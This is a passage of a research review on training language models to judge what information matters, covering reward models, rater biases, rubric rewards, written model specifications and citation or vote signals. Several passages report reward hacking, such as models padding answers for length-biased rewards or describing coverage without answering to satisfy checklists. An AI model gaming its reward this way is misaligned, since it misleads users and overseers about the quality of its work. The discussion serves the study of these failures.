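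Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method for cases where nobody recorded the missing fact. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that raters disagree because of some hidden context. In the dataset they used to test this, some raters had looked for helpful answers and others for answers that refused harmful requests, and the method detected the conflict. Penalising answers with a wide range of scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a system into helping with something harmful. For the trial summary, the system could respond to a wide range by asking who is reading, but the range wouldn't show which readers want the background.

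Labels such as "patient" are coarse, so other researchers fit rewards to individuals. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) assume that each person's reward is a weighted mixture of a few basic rewards shared by everyone. The model learns the basic rewards from many people, then estimates a new user's weights from about ten of her responses. People preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. The method works only if the shared rewards include what matters to the new user. For example, if none of them concerns rare harms, no weighting can express her worry about her liver.

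*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight personalisation methods on three datasets. Performance differed by as much as 36% between methods when users disagreed strongly, and personalisation could make models up to 20% worse on safety. The safety result matters for summaries because these methods learn what a person likes, which may differ from what she needs. If a patient always picked the more reassuring summary, her personal reward model would learn to give higher scores to summaries that leave out the liver injury. Pooled ratings might protect her, since other patients would want to know about it.

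### What raters reward in place of importance

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied models trained by RLHF in three settings. Most of the rise in reward came from longer answers, and rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. They traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had learned from the comparison data to rely too heavily on length. Raters may have had good reasons for choosing longer answers, since these often contain more of what matters. But a reward model can learn to favour length without learning those reasons, and a system can then raise its score by adding text of any kind. A limit of 150 words stops the summary from growing, but the system can still fill the space with whatever sounds thorough.

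Confident wording also misleads people. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers that were more or less assertive and asked people to mark the errors. People missed more factual errors in the more assertive answers. There was also preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. In the drug trial, the liver injury finding most needs cautious wording, because three cases could be due to chance. A summary that states the benefit firmly and omits the uncertain harm may well look more authoritative than one that explains the doubt.

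Users share these habits with paid raters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people prefer fluent, agreeable answers that inspire confidence, even when such answers make them less sceptical than they should be. If so, collecting ratings from users instead wouldn't remove the problem.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, treats such failures as limits of human supervision in general. It names five bottlenecks: biased judgements that shift with the context, disagreement over values, scarce attention, weak counterfactual reasoning, and a lack of the expertise needed to check answers. The paper proposes research and doesn't measure how much each bottleneck matters, but all five apply to a physician who rates trial summaries. Scarce attention is probably the most pressing, because a physician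 with sixty comparisons to finish can't read sixty forty-page reports, so she judges most summaries by how they read.

Context-sensitive judgement means that a rating depends on things that shouldn't affect it. The workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* gives several examples from psychology. An irrelevant extra option can change which of two others people prefer, anchoring can distort their estimates, and people often stop searching once they find something good enough. A summary that omits the liver injury may get a high rating next to one that invents a result, but a low rating next to a complete one. The proposal notes that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of long, open-ended text, so nobody knows how large these effects are in the data developers use.

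People are limited in their counterfactual reasoning, meaning they have trouble working out what would have happened otherwise. To rate importance properly, a physician would have to imagine what the patient would do with each summary and how that would turn out, which is much the same as calculating the value of information. A physician choosing in two minutes is unlikely to do this. The same limit may help explain why preference training seemed to make models worse at judging when to ask clarifying questions.

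An online dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that raters' errors are regular and predictable, so a model that perfectly learns their ratings also learns their errors. One participant argues that a reward model can safely be a little wrong everywhere, and that the danger comes from areas where ratings are very far from what people want. The other wonders whether enough examples could define a concept in every respect that matters. That hope seems reasonable for qualities that raters can see, but it fails for omissions they never notice, since these don't affect the ratings. The dialogue is mostly about far more powerful systems and outcomes far worse than a poor summary, but this part of the argument doesn't depend on either.

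Reward models have improved a lot since 2020, and the tests have become harder. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model has to pick the best of four answers. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original benchmark, partly because guessing gets 25% with four answers and 50% with two. One category in the new test covers staying on topic. Another covers questions with several equally good answers, where a reward model should rank every right answer above the wrong ones without strongly favouring any of the right ones. That skill would also help a model judge summaries that are on a par. Neither category tests whether a model notices that a fluent, accurate answer has left out the most important fact.

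### Asking raters for more than a choice

When a physician prefers summary A to summary B, the choice doesn't show whether B contained an irrelevant sentence, contained a false one or left out a fact. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to label such problems separately in long answers to factual questions. The annotators marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases, false or unsupported sentences, and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of these three groups of errors and combined the models with weights. The resulting system did better than one trained on ordinary comparisons.

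For the drug trial, an annotator could mark the number of hospitals as irrelevant and the liver injury as missing, and the system would learn from both. This improves on a bare choice between answers, but a developer still has to set the weight on each kind of error, and so decide how many irrelevant phrases to accept to avoid one omission. When the researchers lowered the weight on irrelevance, the system wrote longer and fuller answers. Annotators must also know what a complete answer contains before they can mark anything as missing.

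In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise computer code, to help raters notice more errors. To produce examples with known faults, people inserted subtle bugs into code and described each bug as if they had just found it. For naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's criticisms to those written by human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model also found hundreds of errors in training data that earlier raters had called flawless.

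However, the critics also flagged trivial problems and bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many problems a critic listed. A longer list included more real bugs, but also more false and trivial problems. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist.

The trade-off would be harder to manage for summaries than for code, which programmers can often run to find out whether a bug is real. A critic that listed everything a 150-word summary leaves out of a forty-page report would catch every serious omission, but it would be useless because nearly all of its criticisms would be accurate but trivial. A useful critic would have to recognise that omitting the liver injury matters more than omitting the number of hospitals, which is the judgement of importance the developer was trying to obtain.

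Newer evidence on assistance is less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting deceptive or unsafe behaviour by AI systems. Groups of three people voting without help were right on 62.5% of items, and a version of Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The groups and the model often erred on different items, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right on 78%.

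The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy hardly changed. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. For Gemini, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. With help, raters did better on the items that the models got right, and they agreed with the models more often, including when the models were wrong.

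These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the change, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned raters at random. None of the tasks involved summaries either. If the effect is real, a developer who gives raters an AI assistant to save their attention may train a reward model on ratings that repeat the assistant's oversights, which human ratings were supposed to correct.

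Shi and colleagues suggest showing raters evidence without the model's verdict, an approach that helped people judge what to trust in earlier research on fact-checking. For the drug trial, a program could display the passages of the report that a summary doesn't cover and let the physician decide which ones matter. But the report is forty pages long, so the program would have to choose which passages to show first, and a physician short of time might never reach the liver injury.

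## Learning from rubrics and written principles

A physician who has read all forty pages could instead write one list of what a good summary of the heart-drug trial must contain, and let a program check thousands of summaries against it. Such a list of criteria, usually weighted, is called a rubric. If one criterion is "states the risk of liver injury", the program only has to look for that fact, which is much easier than noticing that something is missing without being told what to look for.

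### From criteria to a reward

Suppose the physician writes four criteria for a summary meant for patients.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States the benefit | +5 |
| States the risk of liver injury | +8 |
| Uses plain words | +4 |
| Contains padding | −3 |

A language model acts as the judge and decides whether a summary meets each criterion. The reward is the total number of points divided by 17, the most that any summary can earn:

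r(x, y) = (1/17) · Σ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y).

Here wⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if summary y of report x meets it and 0 if it doesn't. *EvoRubrics* (2026) also divides by the positive points, which makes scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. In training, the system writes several summaries of the same report, the judge scores them all, and the higher-scoring ones become more likely.

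A summary that states the benefit in plain words but pads it out scores (5 + 4 − 3)/17 = 6/17. One that gives only the liver risk, in technical language, scores 8/17, so training favours it. If the physician had given 8 points to the benefit and 5 to the risk, the scores would be 9/17 and 5/17, and training would favour the padded summary. The formula only adds up points, so a person or a model had to judge what was important for this trial and this kind of reader when setting the weights. A rubric for cardiologists would need points for the method and probably none for plain words.

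### Rubrics for medical answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this idea to evaluation. It contains 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, nearly ten per conversation. Language models judge whether answers meet these criteria.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of this kind as a training signal. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, guided by a reference answer to each. It labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, much as TREC's assessors labelled facts "vital" or "okay". The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by having it write 16 answers to each question and having GPT-4o mini judge them.

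On HealthBench, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on ratings from 1 to 10 that the judge gave without criteria. Rubrics written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct. Gunjal and colleagues didn't compare their method with a reward model fitted to human choices, so the 31% gain isn't evidence that rubrics work better than learning from those choices.

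One of their published rubrics shows how easily weights can go wrong. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give over four hours to a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has 22 positive points, including 5 for applying the formula, 5 for recommending the safe dose and 3 for using the patient's data accurately. It takes off 1 point for not mentioning the risk of overcorrection.

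An answer that applies the formula to the patient's data and recommends all 780 without a warning gets 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 points. An answer that just recommends 150 gets 5 − 1 = 4, so the first answer scores higher even though it is dangerous. A full, careful answer would score higher than both, so training may still teach the model to give one.

For a further test, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and held out 1,000 others.

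| Source of the reward | Score on held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Marks from 1 to 10, no criteria | 23.9% |
| Marks from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a model, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by clinicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model, with reference answers | 35.9% |

When a model was given a reference answer, it wrote rubrics about as useful as those the clinicians wrote. Without the reference answer, its rubrics were barely better than showing the judge the reference answer. Most of the medical judgement therefore seems to have come from whoever wrote the reference answers.

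The weights made surprisingly little difference. Training with complete rubrics gave a score of 37.2%, and removing the importance labels gave 38.8%. Apparently similar rubrics scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another, so gaps of this size may be noise. One likely reason the weights had so little effect is that the answers could be long. A long answer can meet every criterion and get full marks whatever the weights are. Importance matters much more in a 150-word summary, where a sentence about the method may leave no room for the one about the liver.

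The best-performing version in the main experiments also left the weighing to the judge. GPT-4o mini read the labelled criteria and gave the whole answer a single mark, so nobody could see exactly how much each criterion counted. Gunjal and colleagues found that adding up fixed points for each criterion was easier to interpret but more brittle.

### Checklists compared with preference rewards

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists with reward models. They took 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots and had a model write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each one. They first showed the model answers of varying quality and asked it for all the ways an answer might fail. The model also rated the importance of each question from 0 to 100.

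A larger model then scored pairs of answers on every item. It scored each answer 25 times per item, and the researchers averaged the results because single scores varied. For items that a program could check exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the model also wrote the program. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average.

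Checklists were the only source of feedback that improved the model on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, which tests whether answers meet every constraint in a request, checklists raised the model's score from 71.4% to 75.3%, while training against Skywork, a leading reward model, lowered it to 69.5%. The gain from checklists was largest for constraints on content, such as a request to consider inflation when discussing interest rates, where the score rose from 60.0% to 66.4%. Skywork lowered that score to 52.8%. Checklists evidently helped the model attend to everything the user had asked for, which is one part of relevance.

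The paper's title still overstates its results. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the model trained with the Skywork reward model won 44.8% of its comparisons, while the one trained with checklists won 36.2%. The Skywork-trained model also did slightly better on Arena-Hard, another general test. Checklists seem to work best when the request states what matters. If a patient types "summarise this trial" without mentioning her liver, a checklist based on her request may leave it out too.

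Showing the model sample answers is a sensible way to find such omissions if some of the answers mention the liver injury and others don't. If they all leave it out, the model has to identify the gap by itself. Viswanathan and colleagues checked 50 requests by hand and found the checklists based on sample answers more comprehensive than those based on the request alone (82.0 against 74.0). But GPT-4o assessed all 500 requests and rated the checklists based on sample answers less comprehensive (64.8 against 69.2).

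In early experiments, the trained model sometimes described what an answer would cover instead of giving the answer. An overview that promises to explain the benefit, the risks and the method can seem to satisfy three checklist items while telling the patient nothing. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added the same requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. The answer had to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and suit its context. This is close to Grice's "Be relevant", and it leaves the judge to decide what is relevant in each case.

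### Rubrics that change during training

Once a system has learned to state the benefit every time, that criterion adds 5 points to every summary and no longer helps distinguish good summaries from bad ones. *RARE* (2026) describes this as one weakness of fixed criteria and reward hacking as another, because a system can exploit incomplete criteria to raise its score without doing the task better.

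*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested how serious the hacking is by training with the standard method and measuring quality with a signal that was not part of the reward. The reward and this signal diverged late in training, which the paper attributes to hacking rather than bias in the judge. The timing suggests that a developer who tests only the final system could miss a better version from earlier in the run.

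As a remedy, *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that the system can't rely on any one of them. All the answers to a given prompt are scored with the same reduced rubric. This causes a problem when one criterion matters far more than the rest. If the liver criterion is left out, the padded summary from the earlier example gets 6 out of 9 and the one that gives only the risk gets 0. The method relies on other training steps to correct this.

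Most of the other 2026 methods rewrite the rubric as the system improves. *RARE* proposes new criteria from the differences between the system's current answers. *EvoRubrics* trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the model that must satisfy them. *MetaRubric* also revises the rubric using the system's answers, and gives explicit credit for covering the content and supporting it. It compares the training reward with the scores of three stronger judges on a separate test set. This is better than relying on the training judge alone, though all three could share the same bias.

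Revising a rubric can also remove a criterion that is still needed. If the liver criterion disappears because every summary now meets it, later summaries may stop mentioning the injury. *AMARIS* (2026) therefore keeps one set of criteria fixed and revises only a second set. It also instructs the model that revises the rubric to avoid drastic changes while training is going well and to merge criteria that overlap. Overlapping criteria unintentionally give extra weight to the content they share. If "states the risk of liver injury" and "names the main danger" are worth 8 points each, one sentence about the liver scores 16.

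*RubricArmor* (2026) points out a more basic limit of revising criteria from the system's own answers, which is that such rubrics adapt only to behaviour that has already occurred in training. It instead simulates a system that tries to exploit the rubric, and repairs the faults this exposes before training starts. This should catch summaries that promise to discuss the risks but never do. It may not reveal a missing criterion, because the simulation also needs some way of recognising a bad answer.

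A program can check some criteria without a judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that one group of researchers got better results by combining exact checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions than by using either alone. For the drug trial, a program could check that the summary gives the heart attack rates as 4 in 100 and 3 in 100, and the judge could assess the rest.

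### Describing good judgement in ordinary language

A rubric for the heart-drug trial doesn't help with a question about a mortgage, so developers also write general documents about how a model should respond to anybody. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2026. Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read, whereas OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its document is primarily for people, who can use it to debate how models should behave.

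Anthropic and OpenAI both want models to work out what a request means instead of following its wording. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one is too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument is too liberal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Its guidance on actions with side effects lists considerations to balance, such as avoiding irreversible steps and keeping actions in proportion to the goal.

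Anthropic's approach to volunteering information distinguishes what a person asks for from what she ultimately wants. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it needn't fix them. By the same reasoning, a patient who asks only whether the heart drug prevents heart attacks should hear about the liver injury, because she is probably deciding whether to take the drug. This reasoning is an informal, non-numerical version of the value of information.

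Companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses, including on subjects that matter to the person asking. In Anthropic's example, an airline tells Claude not to talk about the weather, even if customers ask. The weather is highly relevant to a traveller worried about a storm, but Claude should generally comply and tell the customer that it can't discuss the subject. A new employee would do the same, assuming that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays.

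Volunteering information can also go too far. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A good answer provides the plan, and a bad one begins with ethical questions for the user to consider first. Those questions bear on whether to start the company, but she didn't ask about that. The programmer, by contrast, would almost certainly want to know about the second bug. Without an estimate of what the user wants, the principle "mention what she would need to know" could justify the ethics lecture as well as the bug warning.

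The documents also cover how to fit an answer to its reader. OpenAI lets implicit cues change some defaults, such as tone and style, but others, such as truthfulness and objectivity, change only when a user explicitly asks. A model can therefore write more technically for someone who sounds like a cardiologist and more gently for a patient who sounds anxious, but it shouldn't make a drug seem safer to the patient than it is.

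Anthropic has Claude treat a user as an adult member of the public unless there is reason to think otherwise. A company can tell Claude to believe what users say about their occupations and adjust its answers to suit them, which would let a hospital's system give the cardiologist her technical summary. If a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask what the person meant. This advice is sensible but doesn't specify how ambiguous a request must be before asking is worth the trouble, which the models in earlier experiments misjudged.

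Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules, and argues in its announcement of the constitution that models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways to cope with new situations. A rule such as "always mention liver injury" would make Claude warn a medical student who only wanted to understand how the trial assigned its patients. A model that knew the rule existed because patients may want to weigh the danger could leave the warning out. Anthropic also worries that a rigid rule might teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about helping the user.

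OpenAI relies more on explicit policies, partly because a model rarely has full information about a user's situation and partly because written policies make its behaviour easier to predict and criticise. OpenAI also argues that greater intelligence won't settle every trade-off, since people disagree about values. The two physicians' disagreement about whether to lead with the liver injury is an example. But OpenAI doesn't expect explicit rules to cover everything either, so the companies differ mainly in how much they leave to the model's judgement.

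### Whether the documents change behaviour

Developers can use written principles in training by having a model apply them. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle. A model then compares pairs of answers using such principles, and its choices replace some of the human choices used to fit a reward model. Anthropic says its current constitution plays a crucial role in training. OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written policies before they answer. It uses different techniques for different parts of its Model Spec.

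Alongside its 2026 essay, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI's models have complied better over time, and the company believes this mostly reflects real improvement, with judging older models by newer policies having a small effect. This is encouraging, but OpenAI evaluated its own models, and newer models differ from older ones in much more than how they learned the Model Spec. Gunjal and colleagues provide better evidence that written criteria can change behaviour, because they trained the same starting model with different rewards. However, they tested short rubrics for particular questions, not a long document of general principles.

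OpenAI gives several reasons why its models still depart from the text. Training may lag behind the latest version or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation that users create. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then fail in new situations.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a February 2026 update made GPT-5.2 Instant more reliable at putting the most important information first. A March update to GPT-5.3 Instant aimed to improve tone, relevance and conversational flow, which OpenAI called nuanced problems that benchmarks don't always detect. Within two weeks, another update aimed to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which hold back the information a reader wants. OpenAI gave no figures for these changes and didn't attribute them to the Model Spec.

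Some written guidance becomes unnecessary as models improve. OpenAI's Model Spec used to advise models to show their working before answering hard calculations, but newer models learned to do this in training, and in August 2026 OpenAI removed guidance meant for models that didn't reason before answering. Advice about how to think may well keep disappearing this way, but advice about what to tell a patient is different, because even a more capable model has to find out what the patient cares about.

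### Moving the judgement somewhere else

One objection is that none of these methods specifies the judgement. The physician who gave the liver injury 8 points had already decided how important it was, and what counts as "plain words" or "padding" is left to the judge model. If a document is meant to be given a reading "neither too literal nor too liberal", its interpreter still has to work out what that means, and explaining the phrase would bring back the regress of rules. The results in medicine partly support the objection, since rubrics written without reference answers worked less well and the best method left the weighing to the judge model.

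But moving a judgement can make it easier. A physician can spend an hour with the trial report and write one rubric, which a program can apply to every summary the system produces. The judge's job is also simpler, because deciding whether a summary mentions the liver is easier than deciding which of two summaries is better. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by pairing answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately altered versions. Judges of every size identified the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. The altered answers were presumably easier to reject than a fluent summary with one serious omission, so the result is only moderate evidence that rubrics help in judging summaries.

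A model trained with rubrics can also apply what it learned to cases without one. The model trained on GPT-4o's rubrics did better on HealthBench, where clinicians had written different criteria for different conversations, even though it saw no criteria when it answered. This suggests that the model had at least partly learned the judgement in the rubrics.

A rubric is also easier to challenge than a reward model. A cardiologist who thinks 8 points for the liver injury is too many can see the number and argue for 4, and a patient who would rather know less about the benefit can ask for a different list. This helps when people disagree about values, though it helps less if the judge replaces the points with an overall impression.

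None of this helps with a fact that no one thought to include, such as grapefruit juice in 1985.

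## Learning from citations, votes and edits

After a finding like the grapefruit interaction is published, researchers can cite it, doctors can argue about it online and editors can add it to patient leaflets. Each act leaves a record of what somebody thought worth mentioning, without a developer having to write a criterion or pay for a rating. But people may also cite, vote and edit for reasons other than relevance or importance.

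### Predicting which paper gets cited

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations to train one model to judge research and another to propose it. The paper defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and impact as the total number of citations a paper is expected to receive over time.

The researchers started with 2.1 million papers posted online up to 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and labelled the more cited one as better. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count, so 20 citations against 12 would qualify, but 100 against 80 would not. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

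The judge was a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. It read the two titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned in writing and picked a paper, receiving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 new pairs, against 81.6% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The lead over GPT-5.4 was only 11 pairs and could easily be chance, but the gain from training is far too large to be chance. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The test left out close calls, since the papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations and by at least 50%.

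The judge also improved from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from 2025, and it gained about as much on papers that appeared after the release of the model it was built from. This suggests that it was not simply remembering which papers became famous. A version trained only on computer science improved in mathematics and physics too. The gain was smaller on 160 pairs of biology papers, where the main judge rose from 65.0% to 70.6%.

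Tong and colleagues then trained the second model to read a highly cited paper and propose a follow-up. Such proposals have no correct answer, so the model wrote several for each paper, and a smaller version of the judge compared every proposal with every other. If the model writes G ideas, the reward for each is

r = (number of other ideas it beats) / (G − 1).

An idea that beats two of the model's three other attempts gets a reward of 2/3. The reward depends only on how the idea compares with those attempts, so a mediocre idea can get the maximum reward in a poor batch.

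Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), with no human judges, voted on which of two ideas would attract more citations. The trained 30B generator's idea beat the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. A generator trained against an ordinary Qwen judge, which had no citation training, won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the citation data.

The three models' majority vote also picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, which is some reason to trust it. But a real paper's citations depend on its results as well as its idea, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the generated ideas by experiment. The judge that supplied the reward also answered the same question as the evaluators. If all these models favour a certain kind of abstract, the generator could have won by learning to write that kind.

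### Fashion, fame and the size of a field

A model trained on citations could learn much more about popularity than about importance. Far more people could cite a paper about chatbots than one about a rare liver disease. Well-known authors attract attention, researchers who use a fashionable method cite it, and critics cite papers to refute them.

Pairing papers by subfield and date removes the most obvious differences in audience. The judge did not see author names, so fame could affect it only through the labels and through the topics and phrasing that famous groups favour. Tong and colleagues also tested 541 pairs linked to the same computer science professor and 245 pairs with closely related titles and abstracts. Training still raised accuracy on both sets, by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points.

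These controls make it unlikely that the judge learned only to recognise popular topics or prominent professors' work. But two papers by the same professor may still have different co-authors, and one of two papers on similar topics may use a more fashionable method. The controls also test only whether the judge predicts citations. They can't show that the more cited paper was more important, because the study's definition of impact assumes this.

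Two other measures offer a partial check. After training, the judge's agreement with peer reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference rose from 76.8% to 88.5%, and its agreement with a measure of attention on social media and in the news rose from 78.1% to 86.3%. The first result is encouraging, although the conference pairs came from the best- and worst-rated tenths of submissions. The second is what one would expect if the judge had partly learned what becomes popular.

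Another problem is that citations can take years to accumulate. The counts for the 2025 papers ran only to July 2026, so a finding whose use becomes clear ten years later would already have lost most of its comparisons. Tong and colleagues suggest modelling how citations build up over time.

A citation count also credits a paper as a whole. If researchers cite the heart-drug trial 200 times, the total doesn't show whether they cared about the benefit or the liver injury. To learn what matters within the trial, a developer would have to read the sentences that cite it.

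### One researcher's taste

Citations combine the choices of a whole field, but good researchers can want different things. Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to learn an individual researcher's taste, and both attempts required commissioned judgements.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven quantum-algorithm researchers to choose one proposal from each of 15 pairs. Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty and generality, then estimates how much weight each researcher gives to each criterion. Suppose proposal A is two points ahead on novelty and B is two points ahead on generality. A researcher who weights novelty at 3 and generality at 1 prefers A by 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4 points, while one with the opposite weights prefers B by 4. Two of the seven researchers made opposite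 choices on the same pairs.

Fan and colleagues' personalised system starts with general preferences learned from a panel of language models, which were given information about what happened after each proposal, such as follow-up work and citations. With these preferences alone, it scored 0.680 on the researchers' remaining choices, where 1 is perfect. Adding each researcher's own 15 comparisons raised the score to 0.693. That gain is about one more correct pair in 70, and each researcher had only ten test pairs. When the personalised system started from Tong and colleagues' citation judge instead, it scored 0.644.

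In a second test, the personalised system recorded which proposals twenty researchers opened, refined or adopted while browsing. Its ranking sometimes differed from that of a language model given the same history. In 68% of these cases, excluding ties, the researchers engaged more with the personalised system's choice.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected far more judgements from each person. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 research ideas. The table shows the share of new pairs of ideas that different reward models put in the same order as each PhD researcher did.

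| Reward model trained on ratings by | PhD 1's pairs | PhD 2's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| The three language models | 54–67% | 46–62% |

Each person's own reward model did best, but the other person's came close. The reward models trained on language models' ratings did much worse, which is a reason for caution about Tong and colleagues' all-model jury. Part of that gap may be because those reward models were also given a literature review that the others weren't.

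Gu and colleagues then trained an idea generator for each of the two PhD researchers, who compared its ideas with GPT-4.1's. One researcher preferred their own generator's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17 of 30. Choosing at random would give 19 or more about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence. It also can't separate personal taste from general quality, because neither researcher compared their own generator's ideas with the other generator's.

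Personal taste was also a poor reward on its own. The full system included a second model that penalised ideas for being unoriginal, impractical or unfaithful to earlier work. When Gu and colleagues trained a generator on GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings without those penalties, Terra itself chose the full system's ideas over that generator's in 69 of 76 pairs.

### Votes from people who usually disagree

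In the Community Notes programme on the social network X, contributors write short notes adding context to posts that may mislead people, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Their ratings are judgements about what background readers need, often on political topics. A simple majority vote would let the larger camp decide which notes appear, so X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful.

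The scoring model comes from *Birdwatch* (2022), which uses the programme's original name. It predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n* as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how lenient this rater is. The values f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. The program estimates all these values from the pattern of votes, so nobody enters anyone's politics. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40.

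Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1, all are equally lenient, and μ is 0.2. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0.

| Note | Helpful votes, larger camp | Helpful votes, smaller camp | All votes | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Broadly liked | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

The partisan note fails despite support from 90% of raters because its i_n of 0.3 is too low, while the other note passes with 70%. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, viewpoint accounts for votes that split along the usual lines, and approval from both sides raises i_n. The real program also penalises a large i_n more heavily than large viewpoint values, which makes a high i_n harder to reach.

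The Community Notes model handles one kind of hidden context well, because it infers each rater's viewpoint without being given it. But it finds what suits everybody, which may differ from what each reader needs. Pooled comparisons could lead a system to define hepatotoxicity for both lay readers and experts. If the viewpoint scale separated those two groups, the Community Notes model would probably omit the definition for everyone, including the patients who need it.

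According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X also represents raters' viewpoints with a single dimension to avoid fitting noise. The model therefore corrects for the main division among raters but may miss others, such as one between doctors and patients.

*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that marking a note helpful can count against a rater if the note ends up classed as not helpful. A rater who cares about her standing therefore has a reason to vote for what she predicts the consensus will be, instead of giving her own opinion.

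### Training models on the votes

Community Notes produces far more data than research teams usually commission. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) analysed about 34.6 million ratings from 406,181 raters, more than 500 times the number of comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected for Reddit summaries.

*Supernotes* (2024) used 2.1 million of these ratings to train models that predict how a particular rater would vote on a particular note. Together, the predictions form a simulated jury, which can choose the best of several candidate notes before any real person votes.

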